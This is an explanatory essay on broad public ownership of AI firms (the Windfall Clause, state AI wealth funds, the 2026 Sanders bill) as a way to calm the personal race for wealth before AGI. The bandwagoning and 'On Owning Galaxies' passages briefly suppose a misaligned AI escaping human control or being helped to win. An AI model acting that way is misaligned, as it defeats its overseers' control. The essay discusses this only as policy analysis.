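# Broad ownership of AI as a remedy for the personal race before AGI

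## The personal race before AGI and the case for sharing as a remedy

Broad ownership of AI means any arrangement that gives most or all people a claim on the profits or shares of AI firms. Supporters usually defend it as fair, or as income for people whose work AI takes over. Huang and Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* starts from the common worry that AI will concentrate wealth in a few hands while eroding the value of human work. A less common argument concerns how people behave before this happens. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do, to permanently set everyone's economic position, so they hurry to secure wealth, jobs or connections while they still can. This effort may be called the personal race. If everyone could count on a share of AI's gains, perhaps fewer people would feel they had to join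 it.

### Why positions might freeze

Most people live on wages. An employer pays a wage because the work is worth at least that much and nobody will do it for less. Once a machine can do the same job for the price of its chips and electricity, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that, and the price falls as chips improve. The money that went to workers then goes to whoever owns the chips, the models and the robots. Few people own many such assets. Berggruen and Gardels cite a study of American wealth from 1949 to 2016 which found that working-class households had little to invest and middle-class households mostly owned their homes, while the rich owned businesses.

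This explains why income might move from labour to capital, but the claim that people's relative wealth would then stay fixed needs further steps. Rudolf Laine made the case in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, and the blogger Scott Alexander set out its logic in a reply, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In this argument, AI takes over the work of entrepreneurs too, so people can no longer get ahead by founding a company. Everybody also has access to about equally good AI investment advice and so earns about the same return, which keeps the ratio between any two fortunes about the same however large both become. Just before AGI, shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else, so relative wealth would change fastest in the last years before it becomes fixed.

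Cheap AI labour would also reduce the political pressure to redistribute. Rich countries redistribute partly because their power depends on an educated workforce that can make demands.

The essay *Dos Capital* describes a harsher possibility, in which large fortunes have better investment opportunities than small ones and inequality grows without limit. It lists many conditions for this outcome. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and keep making sensible investment decisions in a world of minds stronger than their own. Governments must never redistribute much, and somebody must respect private property claims indefinitely and at any scale. Alexander doubts the condition about governments. He thinks it "pretty likely" that voters faced with immortal, unemployed plutocrats would tax them until returns on capital fell below the economy's growth rate, which would slowly erode the great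 fortunes.

So the freeze is inferred from a series of assumptions, several of them doubtful. But the personal race can happen even if the inference is wrong, because a person who sees even a one-in-five chance of permanent exclusion has some reason to act on it now.

Laine argues that the danger to such a person is not material poverty. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, for the gift to equal $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would not take long in an economy that doubles every few months. But AGI could raise the floor enormously and still leave the gap wider than ever, where the floor is what a person receives without having raced or won, and the gap is the difference between what winners and non-winners receive.

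The losing side is popularly called the "permanent underclass", meaning people who own little when AGI arrives and can never rise because labour no longer earns money. According to michael-dean-k in *agi-economics*, the economist Gunnar Myrdal coined "underclass" in 1963, when people feared that automation would destroy common jobs. The recent slogan is that people have two or three years to escape. Alexander traces it to several essays, including Laine's and one by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, and observes that it circulates among well-off people in Silicon Valley and hardly at all among the poor.

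### Scrambling for position and siding with a winner

People who believe in the freeze can respond by scrambling for position under the existing rules. An engineer might join an AI company for the equity despite doubts about AI safety, and an investor might move her savings into three AI stocks. Alexander's advice to anyone hoping to come out ahead is mostly to buy index funds, because the upside is so large that it would be silly to risk missing it. But an index fund roughly preserves its owner's place in the ranking, so anyone who wants to move up has to make a more concentrated bet. The scramble can also lead people to oppose delay. An employee whose shares will be worth a fortune at AGI loses something from every safety rule that postpones it, and more if a rival gets there first.

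Other people may look for a patron. Political scientists use the term bandwagoning for a weaker side joining an expected winner in the hope of reward. Employees might go along with a company head who uses the firm's AI to seize power. Officials might attach themselves to a firm they expect to dominate, and small countries might align with whichever large state they expect to control AGI. Someone might even help a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, because he thinks it will win and reward him.

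The scrambler assumes that property law will survive AGI and wants to own a lot when AGI arrives. The bandwagoner suspects that the favour of whoever is in charge will matter more than owning shares. Because their expectations differ, a remedy that works on the scrambler may have no effect on the bandwagoner.

### The remedy and its four premises

Proposals for broad ownership fall into four families:

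- Under the Windfall Clause, an AI firm commits in advance to give away part of any extremely large future profits; O'Keefe and colleagues published the idea, and in the judgement of Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, it has mostly sat on the shelf since.
- An AI wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares in AI firms and spends or distributes the returns, and OpenAI has proposed one for Americans, as Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports.
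- Universal basic capital gives each person income-producing assets of their own, such as shares.
- A citizen equity fund receives company shares and passes the shares or their value to individual citizens.

Broad ownership is usually compared with universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without any ownership of assets. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once funded a study of cash payments but now favors ownership. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, quotes him preferring "universal basic wealth". Ownership can also give people some say over what firms do. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* ranks both state funds and universal basic capital above basic income in this respect, and adds that a democratically run fund voting a large block of shares might in some ways give citizens more control than scattered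 individual holdings would. The plans now in the news include Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that every major AI lab put half its stock into a public fund. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, objects that these plans leave the equity with the government and do not explain how a citizen would ever earn a stake, hold it or receive money from it.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that AGI companies encourage people all over the world to buy shares and that governments reduce the risk of expropriation. This would spread ownership widely among people with money to invest. But because people would have to buy their shares, it would also reward the same accumulation of wealth that broad ownership is supposed to calm.

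For any of these schemes to weaken the personal race, four things have to hold.

1. *A guaranteed share lowers the gain from racing.* Racing buys a better chance of ending up on the winning side of the gap. A share has to narrow the gap, or make losing less frightening, before it changes anyone's plans.
2. *The share is large enough and reaches the people who race.* If Alexander is right about who repeats the slogan, many of them already earn far more than the average, and a payment that would transform a cleaner's life might not make a software engineer turn down a job.
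3. *People believe that the promise will hold.* It has to be a credible commitment, one that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or costly for whoever made it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their stake and assigned everything above that to a nonprofit, then announced that it planned to change the structure.
4. *The share also lowers the reward for backing a controller.* Somebody with a secure income has less need of a patron. But a patron can offer power and protection as well as money, and may be able to cancel the share.

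Promising people a share would do little to slow the race unless the share is large and people believe they will receive it. Even then, people could keep racing because others are.

### Who has made the argument

The clearest statement of this argument came out of a dispute over *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Also known as Plan A, it is a recommendation for how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Citizens in this future have a very high minimum income from a dividend pegged to computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the dividend's size as $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035. But the plan's epilogue also distributes claims on distant galaxies and lets people trade them for assets on Earth, so those who were wealthy before AGI permanently end up with much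 more of the universe than others.

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that publishing this as a tolerable outcome creates bad incentives today. If people expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, each does best by grabbing as much as possible beforehand, which means gambling, taking less care and resisting any rule that delays their gains. The critics say the scenario's own supplement on space governance contains a similar warning that people who expect bargaining power to decide how the future is divided will spend the crucial period competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

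The critics also argued that even a rich underclass could have grounds for complaint. People lose interest in more mansions after the first few, but they may keep wanting more years of life. In a far future where minds run on energy and computation, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Even $1.6 million a year will not calm people who believe this is at stake.

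The epilogue does include a plan to counter this, which would reserve a tenth of all resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critics expect people who face permanent inequality to accumulate anyway, and others to game the reward. They would prefer inalienable shares, which holders may not sell, pledge or give away, or a rule that leaves most of space unassigned so that later generations can compete for it. Leaving space unassigned is hardly a form of ownership, but it would weaken the freeze directly by making what people hold on the day of AGI matter less.

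This argument about incentives is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The critics cite the "escape the permanent underclass" memes as a sign that the scramble has begun. The memes show that people talk about this fear, but not how many have changed jobs, risked their savings or opposed a safety rule because of it, let alone how many would have acted differently if they had owned a share of AI.

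A parallel argument about states has received more attention. *How to make the future better* recommends assurances about national sovereignty after AGI, so that other countries feel less need to race. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the United States and China agreeing to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would dominate, and individuals insuring one another's wealth on the same basis. As with any insurance, a party that dislikes risk prefers a guaranteed fifth of the resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. The parties have to agree before anyone has won, because the winner would no longer have this reason to share. It is uncertain whether this reasoning applies to individuals, because an engineer weighing a job offer has nobody to make such an agreement with, while two governments can negotiate and watch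 each other.

### The view that the race is pointless anyway

Some writers think the racers are mistaken, whatever the policy. Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026) argues that oligarchic futures occupy a tiny range between two vast ones, one in which everyone dies and one in which everyone has plenty. Even under an oligarchy, he argues, the losers will be fine. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. Alexander would rather people spent the last years of the human era on something that later historians might admire, such as art, a good cause or a discovery, than on trying to end up slightly richer than their neighbours.

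This is partly a joke, and the serious part assumes that the winners will be generous and that oligarchy is unlikely. A voluntary pledge by one rich man is a weak form of the promise that broad ownership is meant to make firm, and anyone who doubts the pledge has a reason to keep racing. Alexander has also been inconsistent about how likely oligarchy is. Six months later, introducing Plan A, he called "oligarchy or extinction" the likely result of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, which he thought could come within a few years.

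Another objection accepts that oligarchy is likely but denies that money would protect anyone from it. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that expecting property rights to survive superintelligence, and AI shares to become tradable for moons, shows a failure of imagination. If AI escapes human control, bank balances stop mattering. If a small group keeps control of it, that group's obvious next move is to shut down every rival AI project, which dispossesses the other capitalists. Visible wealth might even be dangerous. When Sulla took power in Rome, he seized the estates of rich senators who had sided against him.

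Rome also illustrates the longer version of the argument. Over several centuries the senatorial elite bought out or indebted the free smallholders around them, and imperial law eventually tied many farm labourers to the land. The senators had won, but by about the eighth century they were no longer the ruling class anywhere in the former western empire, because power had passed to the soldiers they relied on to keep order. Power could similarly pass from the winners of the current race to the AI they rely on. The analogy is suggestive, but the decline was very long, and some senatorial families adapted and kept a good deal. Someone racing for wealth today might not be deterred by the prospect of losing it after four centuries.

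In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, one reader argued that the survival of property rights is one possibility among many. The reader's reasoning was that AI companies currently train their systems to follow a specification in the spirit the company intended, and have no reason to build a moral sage that redistributes everything instead. An obedient AI might well leave existing claims in place.

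If Lermen is right, the racers are wasting their time, but a citizen's share is no safer than a racer's portfolio, because both are claims on the same companies under the same law. Persuading people that wealth will not protect them could also lead them to stop scrambling for it and instead court whoever they expect to control AI, whose favour would be the only asset still worth having. This is also a poor bet, because leads among AI companies have been too short for anyone to be confident of picking the winner, and a controller whose machines do all the work has little need to repay early supporters.

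## The Windfall Clause: firms promise part of extreme profits

The Windfall Clause requires the least from governments of the four kinds of proposal. A firm signs it voluntarily and pays little or nothing unless its profits become extreme.

The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which proposed a "common good principle" under which people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom thought a commercial firm could honour the principle and still make its investors very rich. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above it would go to humanity as a whole. *Windfall Clause*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits him with the idea and the Centre for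 the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, with developing it.

That centre published the fullest account, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), in which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out how much a signatory might owe, who might receive the money and whether American law would allow the promise. OpenAI helped pay for the work and employed its lead author. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the Clause as a starting point for debate and were not very confident that firms should adopt it.

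The timing of the promise matters most, because firms would sign before anyone knew which of them, if any, would earn a windfall. At that stage, a firm that will probably never earn one gives up little by promising.

### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues tied the payments to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. They avoided a fixed dollar threshold because AI might enlarge the economy so much that a trillion-dollar profit would become ordinary. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. The last column below is calculated from these rates.

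| Annual pre-tax profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit within the bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | about 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | about 47% |

Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when one forecast puts GWP at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). That is just under 2% of GWP. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion a year, a little under a tenth of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, this would come to about $49 each.

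When the report appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits reached the second bracket. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of GWP, so it would have owed nothing. The report found no company in history that would have reached the third bracket. It treats 1% of GWP as the point where a windfall begins. A firm with a 20% profit margin would need half of the world's revenue to reach the fourth bracket.

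Because of the 1% rate below the windfall level, firms start paying small sums early. A firm that has paid for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and the organisations that hand out the money can set up their procedures before large sums arrive. Total payments also rise gradually, so a firm always keeps more by earning more, even when its profits cross a threshold.

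The report sketches three ways to distribute the money:

- A fund run by experts would give grants to whichever projects improved global welfare most.
- A "Windfall Trust" would have every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary.
- An "AI for Good Fund" would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

Only the trust would give individuals a claim of their own, which broad ownership requires. The other two are philanthropy, and someone worried about joining the permanent underclass could not count on receiving anything from them. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that equal cash payments should be the whole plan, because health programmes such as malaria prevention seem to do more good per dollar. This is a reasonable view of how to help the world's poor, but malaria prevention will not calm the people scrambling for position, many of whom are well off.

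### Why a firm might agree

O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060 and then owing $488 billion every year forever. They reduced the value of each payment by 10% for every year of delay and multiplied the total by 1%. Under these assumptions, the promise costs the firm about $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of cash in 2015, gave about $414 million, adjusted to the same year's dollars. Dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay, the usual way to discount at 10%, would raise the cost to about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company can still afford.

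The promise is cheap only because the windfall is unlikely and far away. If a leading firm in 2026 saw a 10% chance of the same payments starting in 2035, the promise would cost it about $228 billion after the usual discounting. O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign.

The benefits of signing, unlike the costs, would start immediately. The firm might earn goodwill among customers and more easily recruit staff who care how it behaves. The report cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. It is unclear whether this holds for AI researchers choosing between large equity offers. An engineer who wants a personal fortune before AGI has a reason to prefer a firm that has not signed, because she is betting on extreme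 profits and the Clause would cut the value of her shares if they came.

Signing might also make governments less eager to tax the firm heavily or seize it. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried something similar in 1946. It had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government 100 million francs for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

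Directors must also have the legal right to make such a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there must act in the corporation's best interests, but judges rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, and they accept that charitable giving can benefit a company. A gift must still be reasonable, and Delaware courts use as a guide the limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, which the report gives as 10% of taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, one side valued a gift to a museum at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court upheld the gift without deciding which figure was right.

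A triggered Clause could cost a firm far more than 10% of its income. *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and compares it to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors had valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The grant was reasonable when the company made it, even though nobody would have approved that sum as a salary in 2005. The paper also argues that shareholders would have only about three years from the signing to sue, so a challenge brought after the windfall arrived would probably fail.

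This legal argument works best for firms that will probably never have to pay, because the more likely a windfall is, the more the promise can be expected to cost and the harder it is to defend as a modest gift. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the awkward implication that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that its prospects of a windfall are not good.

No leading AI firm appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026, though the evidence is thin. In 2023 a critic of the proposal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Larks, knew of no firm that had made such a pledge and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. More recently, Valenti judged that the idea has mostly gone unused. OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns resembled the Clause but had no trigger based on gross world product.

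### How the Clause could slow a race between firms

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the promise to spread wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether it could also make competition between AI developers less dangerous. They added the promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, each firm has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives a payoff of 1 and every other firm receives 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm minds losing. When *e* is 0, a firm does not care who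 wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking if *s* is above Δ/*e*, which limits how safe the leader can be. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

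Under the Clause, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Firms value the donated money less than their own, by a proportion *d* that Bova and colleagues call donation enmity. It ranges from 0, where firms value a donation as much as money they keep, to 1, where a donation is worthless to them. Since the winner and losers benefit equally from the donation, the gap between winning and losing shrinks. Effective enmity falls from *e* to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

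If the firms in the example pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.72, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65 despite the pledge, because it is much more likely to receive a prize. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.20 to about 0.47.

A firm would do even better if its rivals signed and it did not. Bova and colleagues therefore assume that the Clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so each firm compares a race in which all have signed with one in which nobody has. In their first case, firms do not yet know who is ahead. If these firms pledge the whole prize, they have nothing left to race for, and the winner can be fully safe. They will accept this if *d* is at most 1 minus the payoff they expect without the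 Clause.

This condition explains the paper's finding that firms join more readily when competition is more dangerous. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster without the Clause is about 23%, and the firms will sign if *d* is at most about 0.4. With five firms, the same formulas give a 45% chance of disaster and a limit of about 0.67, so the firms would sign even if they liked the donations less than seeing a rival win. Greater enmity and more evenly matched firms also raise the limit. The paper warns policymakers against making the race more dangerous to encourage signing, since the negotiations might fail.

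Bova and colleagues also call the commitment credible, because firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. One exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already develop AI with full safety, since it gains nothing from the Clause and still has to pay. Another weakness is that the model ends with the race and assumes that the winner pays, even though a firm that has won safely has nothing more to gain from the Clause. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but reply that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. Firms may still fail to find one. The condition that everyone must sign is also demanding, because a single developer in an unfriendly country could block the agreement.

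### Whether the money would arrive

A firm with trillions of dollars at stake would look hard for ways to pay less, and O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the obvious ones. If the firm assigns its profits to a subsidiary, the Clause can cover the profits of the whole group. Paying everything out to shareholders first would be illegal, because dividends may come only from what remains after liabilities. Selling the AI to a firm that has not signed should not help either, since the sale price would count as profit and selling the AI for less than it was worth would hurt shareholders.

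Reinvestment is harder to deal with. An AI firm that spends nearly all its revenue on chips and data centres can report little profit while its power and share price grow. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a badly designed Clause could encourage such spending even when it is unnecessary. They suggest basing payments on the firm's market value, which managers would find hard to lower without angering shareholders. But the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

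The promise might also be hard to enforce. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, examines what an English court would do if a firm broke the contract shortly before its windfall. Courts usually award damages for the loss that the breach caused, but they ignore losses that depend on "remote speculation". A judge might well regard the claim that a company is about to earn more than 1% of the world's output as speculation of this kind. The charity would have to prove its case from technical records that the firm controls. Breaking the contract is usually the better bet for the firm, because it might then pay nothing, although it might instead have to pay the full amount plus legal fees.

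A court can also order a firm to keep its promise, but English courts will not normally do this if the promise was a pure gift or if they consider damages adequate. Nor will they force a firm to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. In the post's example, a major shareholder privately sees an 80% chance that one business unit will soon trigger the Clause. The shareholder has the company sell the unit to another firm for shares in that firm, which go straight to the first company's shareholders. The charity would have to show that the unit was worth a fortune when few people believed it, and that the buyer knew about the evasion. O'Keefe's answer about the sale price assumes that everyone can see what the AI is worth.

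The student suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or promising a unique class of shares instead of cash, because English courts more readily order people to hand over things that money cannot replace. The student also suggests that both sides agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, but expects a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. None of these remedies is complete. The student concedes that judges would be much less sceptical if the firm had already made the profits, so the main danger is that a firm gets out of its promise before the profits arrive. *New Sequence* announced a series of posts on seven jurisdictions, including England, India and Singapore, but the student shelved the project in 2023. It is unclear whether American courts would do better.

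The clause can be enforced only if courts still have power over the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a signatory rich enough to owe large sums would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They propose giving the recipients an ownership stake in the firm and access to any AI that could help the firm in litigation. But the recipients would depend on the firm to provide that AI, even while suing it.

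### When the winner controls the giving

The Clause could make the race worse. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that it would shift control of money from a broad group of investors to a few executives. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company can normally spend about 10% of its profits as he likes. If the company has to give away half its profits and he chooses the recipients, he has 5% for himself and another 50% for his causes. He cannot spend that 50% on himself, but many very rich people care more about politics than about luxuries. A rival who detests his politics would then have a stronger reason to beat him.

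This objection applies directly to the model by Bova and colleagues, in which donations narrow the gap between winner and losers because both value them equally. If the winner can fund his own favourite causes, a donation is worth as much to him as cash. If the losers dislike those causes as much as they dislike his profits, their enmity doesn't change and the Clause makes nobody safer. If they dislike the causes more, their enmity rises and the race becomes more dangerous than without the Clause.

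One reply is that in all three of the report's sketches, the money goes to a body the firm does not control. Larks answers that the report only describes these bodies, and that a chief executive would presumably have great influence over how a real one was set up. Board oversight might prevent outright abuse, but many technology founders have boards full of friends. Larks suggests that all firms name the same recipients in advance, and lists equal cash payments to everybody as one option. Such payments would remove the extra prize for executives, and this is the version of the Clause that gives ordinary people a claim of their own.

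Elected governments could instead tax the windfall and decide how to spend it. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the Clause as a middle way in case taxation falls short. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that firms might be more likely to pay them. But a firm can sign a contract without waiting for a legislature, and a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. Most people live in countries without a leading AI company, so a tax in the United States or China may not help them.

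### A race between firms and a race between people

The research on racing and the Clause concerns companies, and its results do not easily apply to individuals. In the model, a firm accepts a smaller prize because this reduces the risk of a disaster that would ruin it too. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company gives up the shares but has almost no effect on that risk, because somebody else takes the job and the race goes on at about the same speed. Millions of people also cannot sign a contract that takes effect only when all of them have joined.

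The Clause could still affect individuals by changing what winners and losers receive. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference version of the report, describes an enforceable Clause as a credible commitment to prevent extreme inequality. The illustrative rates are too low to prevent it. When a firm earns 2% of GWP, its shareholders keep about 90% of the profit before tax, and even at 10% of GWP they keep 82%. An early employee who hoped for shares worth $100 million might end up with $90 million and so have little reason to stop racing.

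The 2020 report comes closest to the argument about the personal race when it suggests that knowing about the Clause could make people less anxious about AI long before any money is paid. This is plausible for someone who fears losing her livelihood and expects a large payment from a trust. But the report gives no evidence that such reassurance would change what people do, and the payment in its own example, about $49 a year, would give few people much reason to feel reassured.

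## AI wealth funds owned by the state

A firm that reinvests everything it earns might owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. An AI wealth fund would still gain, because it would own shares in the firm, and their price rises as soon as investors expect the firm to dominate the economy. Most people have little of this protection now, since the top 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

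Anyone designing such a fund has to decide how it gets its shares, who votes them and who receives the returns. Governments have long invested public wealth, much of it from oil, and paid out the returns.

### Oil funds in Norway and Alaska

Norway taxes oil companies heavily and owns part of its offshore fields. The state puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, mostly in shares. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, puts the fund's value at more than $2 trillion. Under a guideline, the government spends about 3% of that value each year, roughly what the investments should earn after inflation. The money goes into the ordinary budget, so Norwegians benefit through hospitals, schools and pensions rather than direct payments. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, but it controls none of the companies because the fund holds small stakes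 in thousands of them.

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to put part of its oil royalties into a permanent fund, which now holds over $89 billion, according to Senator Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Every year the state pays each resident an equal dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The legislature decides the amount and uses the fund's earnings to pay for public services too, so a larger dividend leaves less for the state budget. Texas and New Mexico also have funds, but Fortune (2026) reports that they have spent the money mainly on education.

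Paying a dividend, as Alaska does, and funding public services both raise the minimum standard of living. Alaska's dividend is easier to notice, and a person worried about losing her wages can count it as income. Public services might help her more, but they don't give her a share she can call her own.

AI shares are harder for a state to obtain than oil money. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to founders, employees and investors. A state has to buy shares from these owners, persuade them to give some up, or take the shares by law. Sanders replies that AI also comes from a public resource, because companies trained it on the books,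 songs, code and conversations of millions of people without asking or paying them. This is a serious moral claim, but it doesn't give the state legal title to a company the way owning land gives it title to the oil underneath.

Oil income also arrives as cash, which a fund can spread across many industries and countries. Norway has gradually exchanged its oil, a single risky asset, for a much safer mix of investments. A fund that receives AI shares and keeps them stays tied to one industry, and it gets no cash until the companies pay dividends or it sells some shares. But shares come with votes, while a royalty gives a state no say in how an oil company is run.

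### The American proposals of 2026

The three American proposals differ most in whether companies have a choice.

| Proposal | Source of the shares | Who votes them | Who receives the returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April) | Left open, perhaps partly contributions from AI companies | Left open | Citizens, through direct payments |
| Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (June) | A compulsory levy that gives the state half of each company | A commission of seven | Citizens, through payments and public services, as Congress decides |
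| Voluntary stakes (reported at 5% in July) | Gifts from companies | Undecided | Undecided, perhaps through investment accounts |

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a 13-page policy paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compared the proposed fund to Alaska's, which also pays citizens directly. OpenAI's fund would buy shares in both AI companies and firms that adopt AI, in case the adopters end up with much of the profit.

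The paper leaves policymakers and companies to work out where the money would come from. Gardels notes that Sam Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay this tax, the public would own about 12% of it after five years, 22% after ten, and half after 27. A gradual tax is easier on investors, but if AGI arrived four years after the tax began, the public would own less than a tenth of each company.

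OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it announced $1 million for 14 outside projects (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). One will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership, pension-based ownership and other models. The results are due in 2027.

The voluntary stakes began as talks between companies and the Trump administration. President Trump had ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. The order did not mention AI, and DeHaven points out that an executive order cannot create such a fund. In June 2026 Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reported that Trump was discussing stakes in AI companies. The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. Universal Asset Owners' *The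 State Buys In* values those shares at about $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped that other AI labs would hand over similar stakes, and that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children, or some other vehicle for the public. Nobody has reported that the other labs agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing from late August, noted that the White House had released no details as of July.

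Without details, a citizen cannot tell whether she would own anything, because the government could hold the 5% itself, as it holds its $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) compares the government's growing portfolio with the shares it held after the 2008 financial crisis. A special inspector general, a congressional panel and government auditors oversaw the earlier programme, but nobody has a comparable duty to oversee the current stakes.

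### How the Sanders bill would work

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. It applies to any company that makes more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year as training methods improve. The bill covers chipmakers and robot manufacturers as well as labs such as OpenAI. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the businesses it covers are worth $14 trillion altogether.

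Each company would pay the levy in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. To give the government a 50% stake, the company would have to issue 100 new shares to the Treasury rather than hand over 50 existing ones, so that the government owns 100 out of 200. The company would receive nothing in return, and existing shareholders' stakes would be halved.

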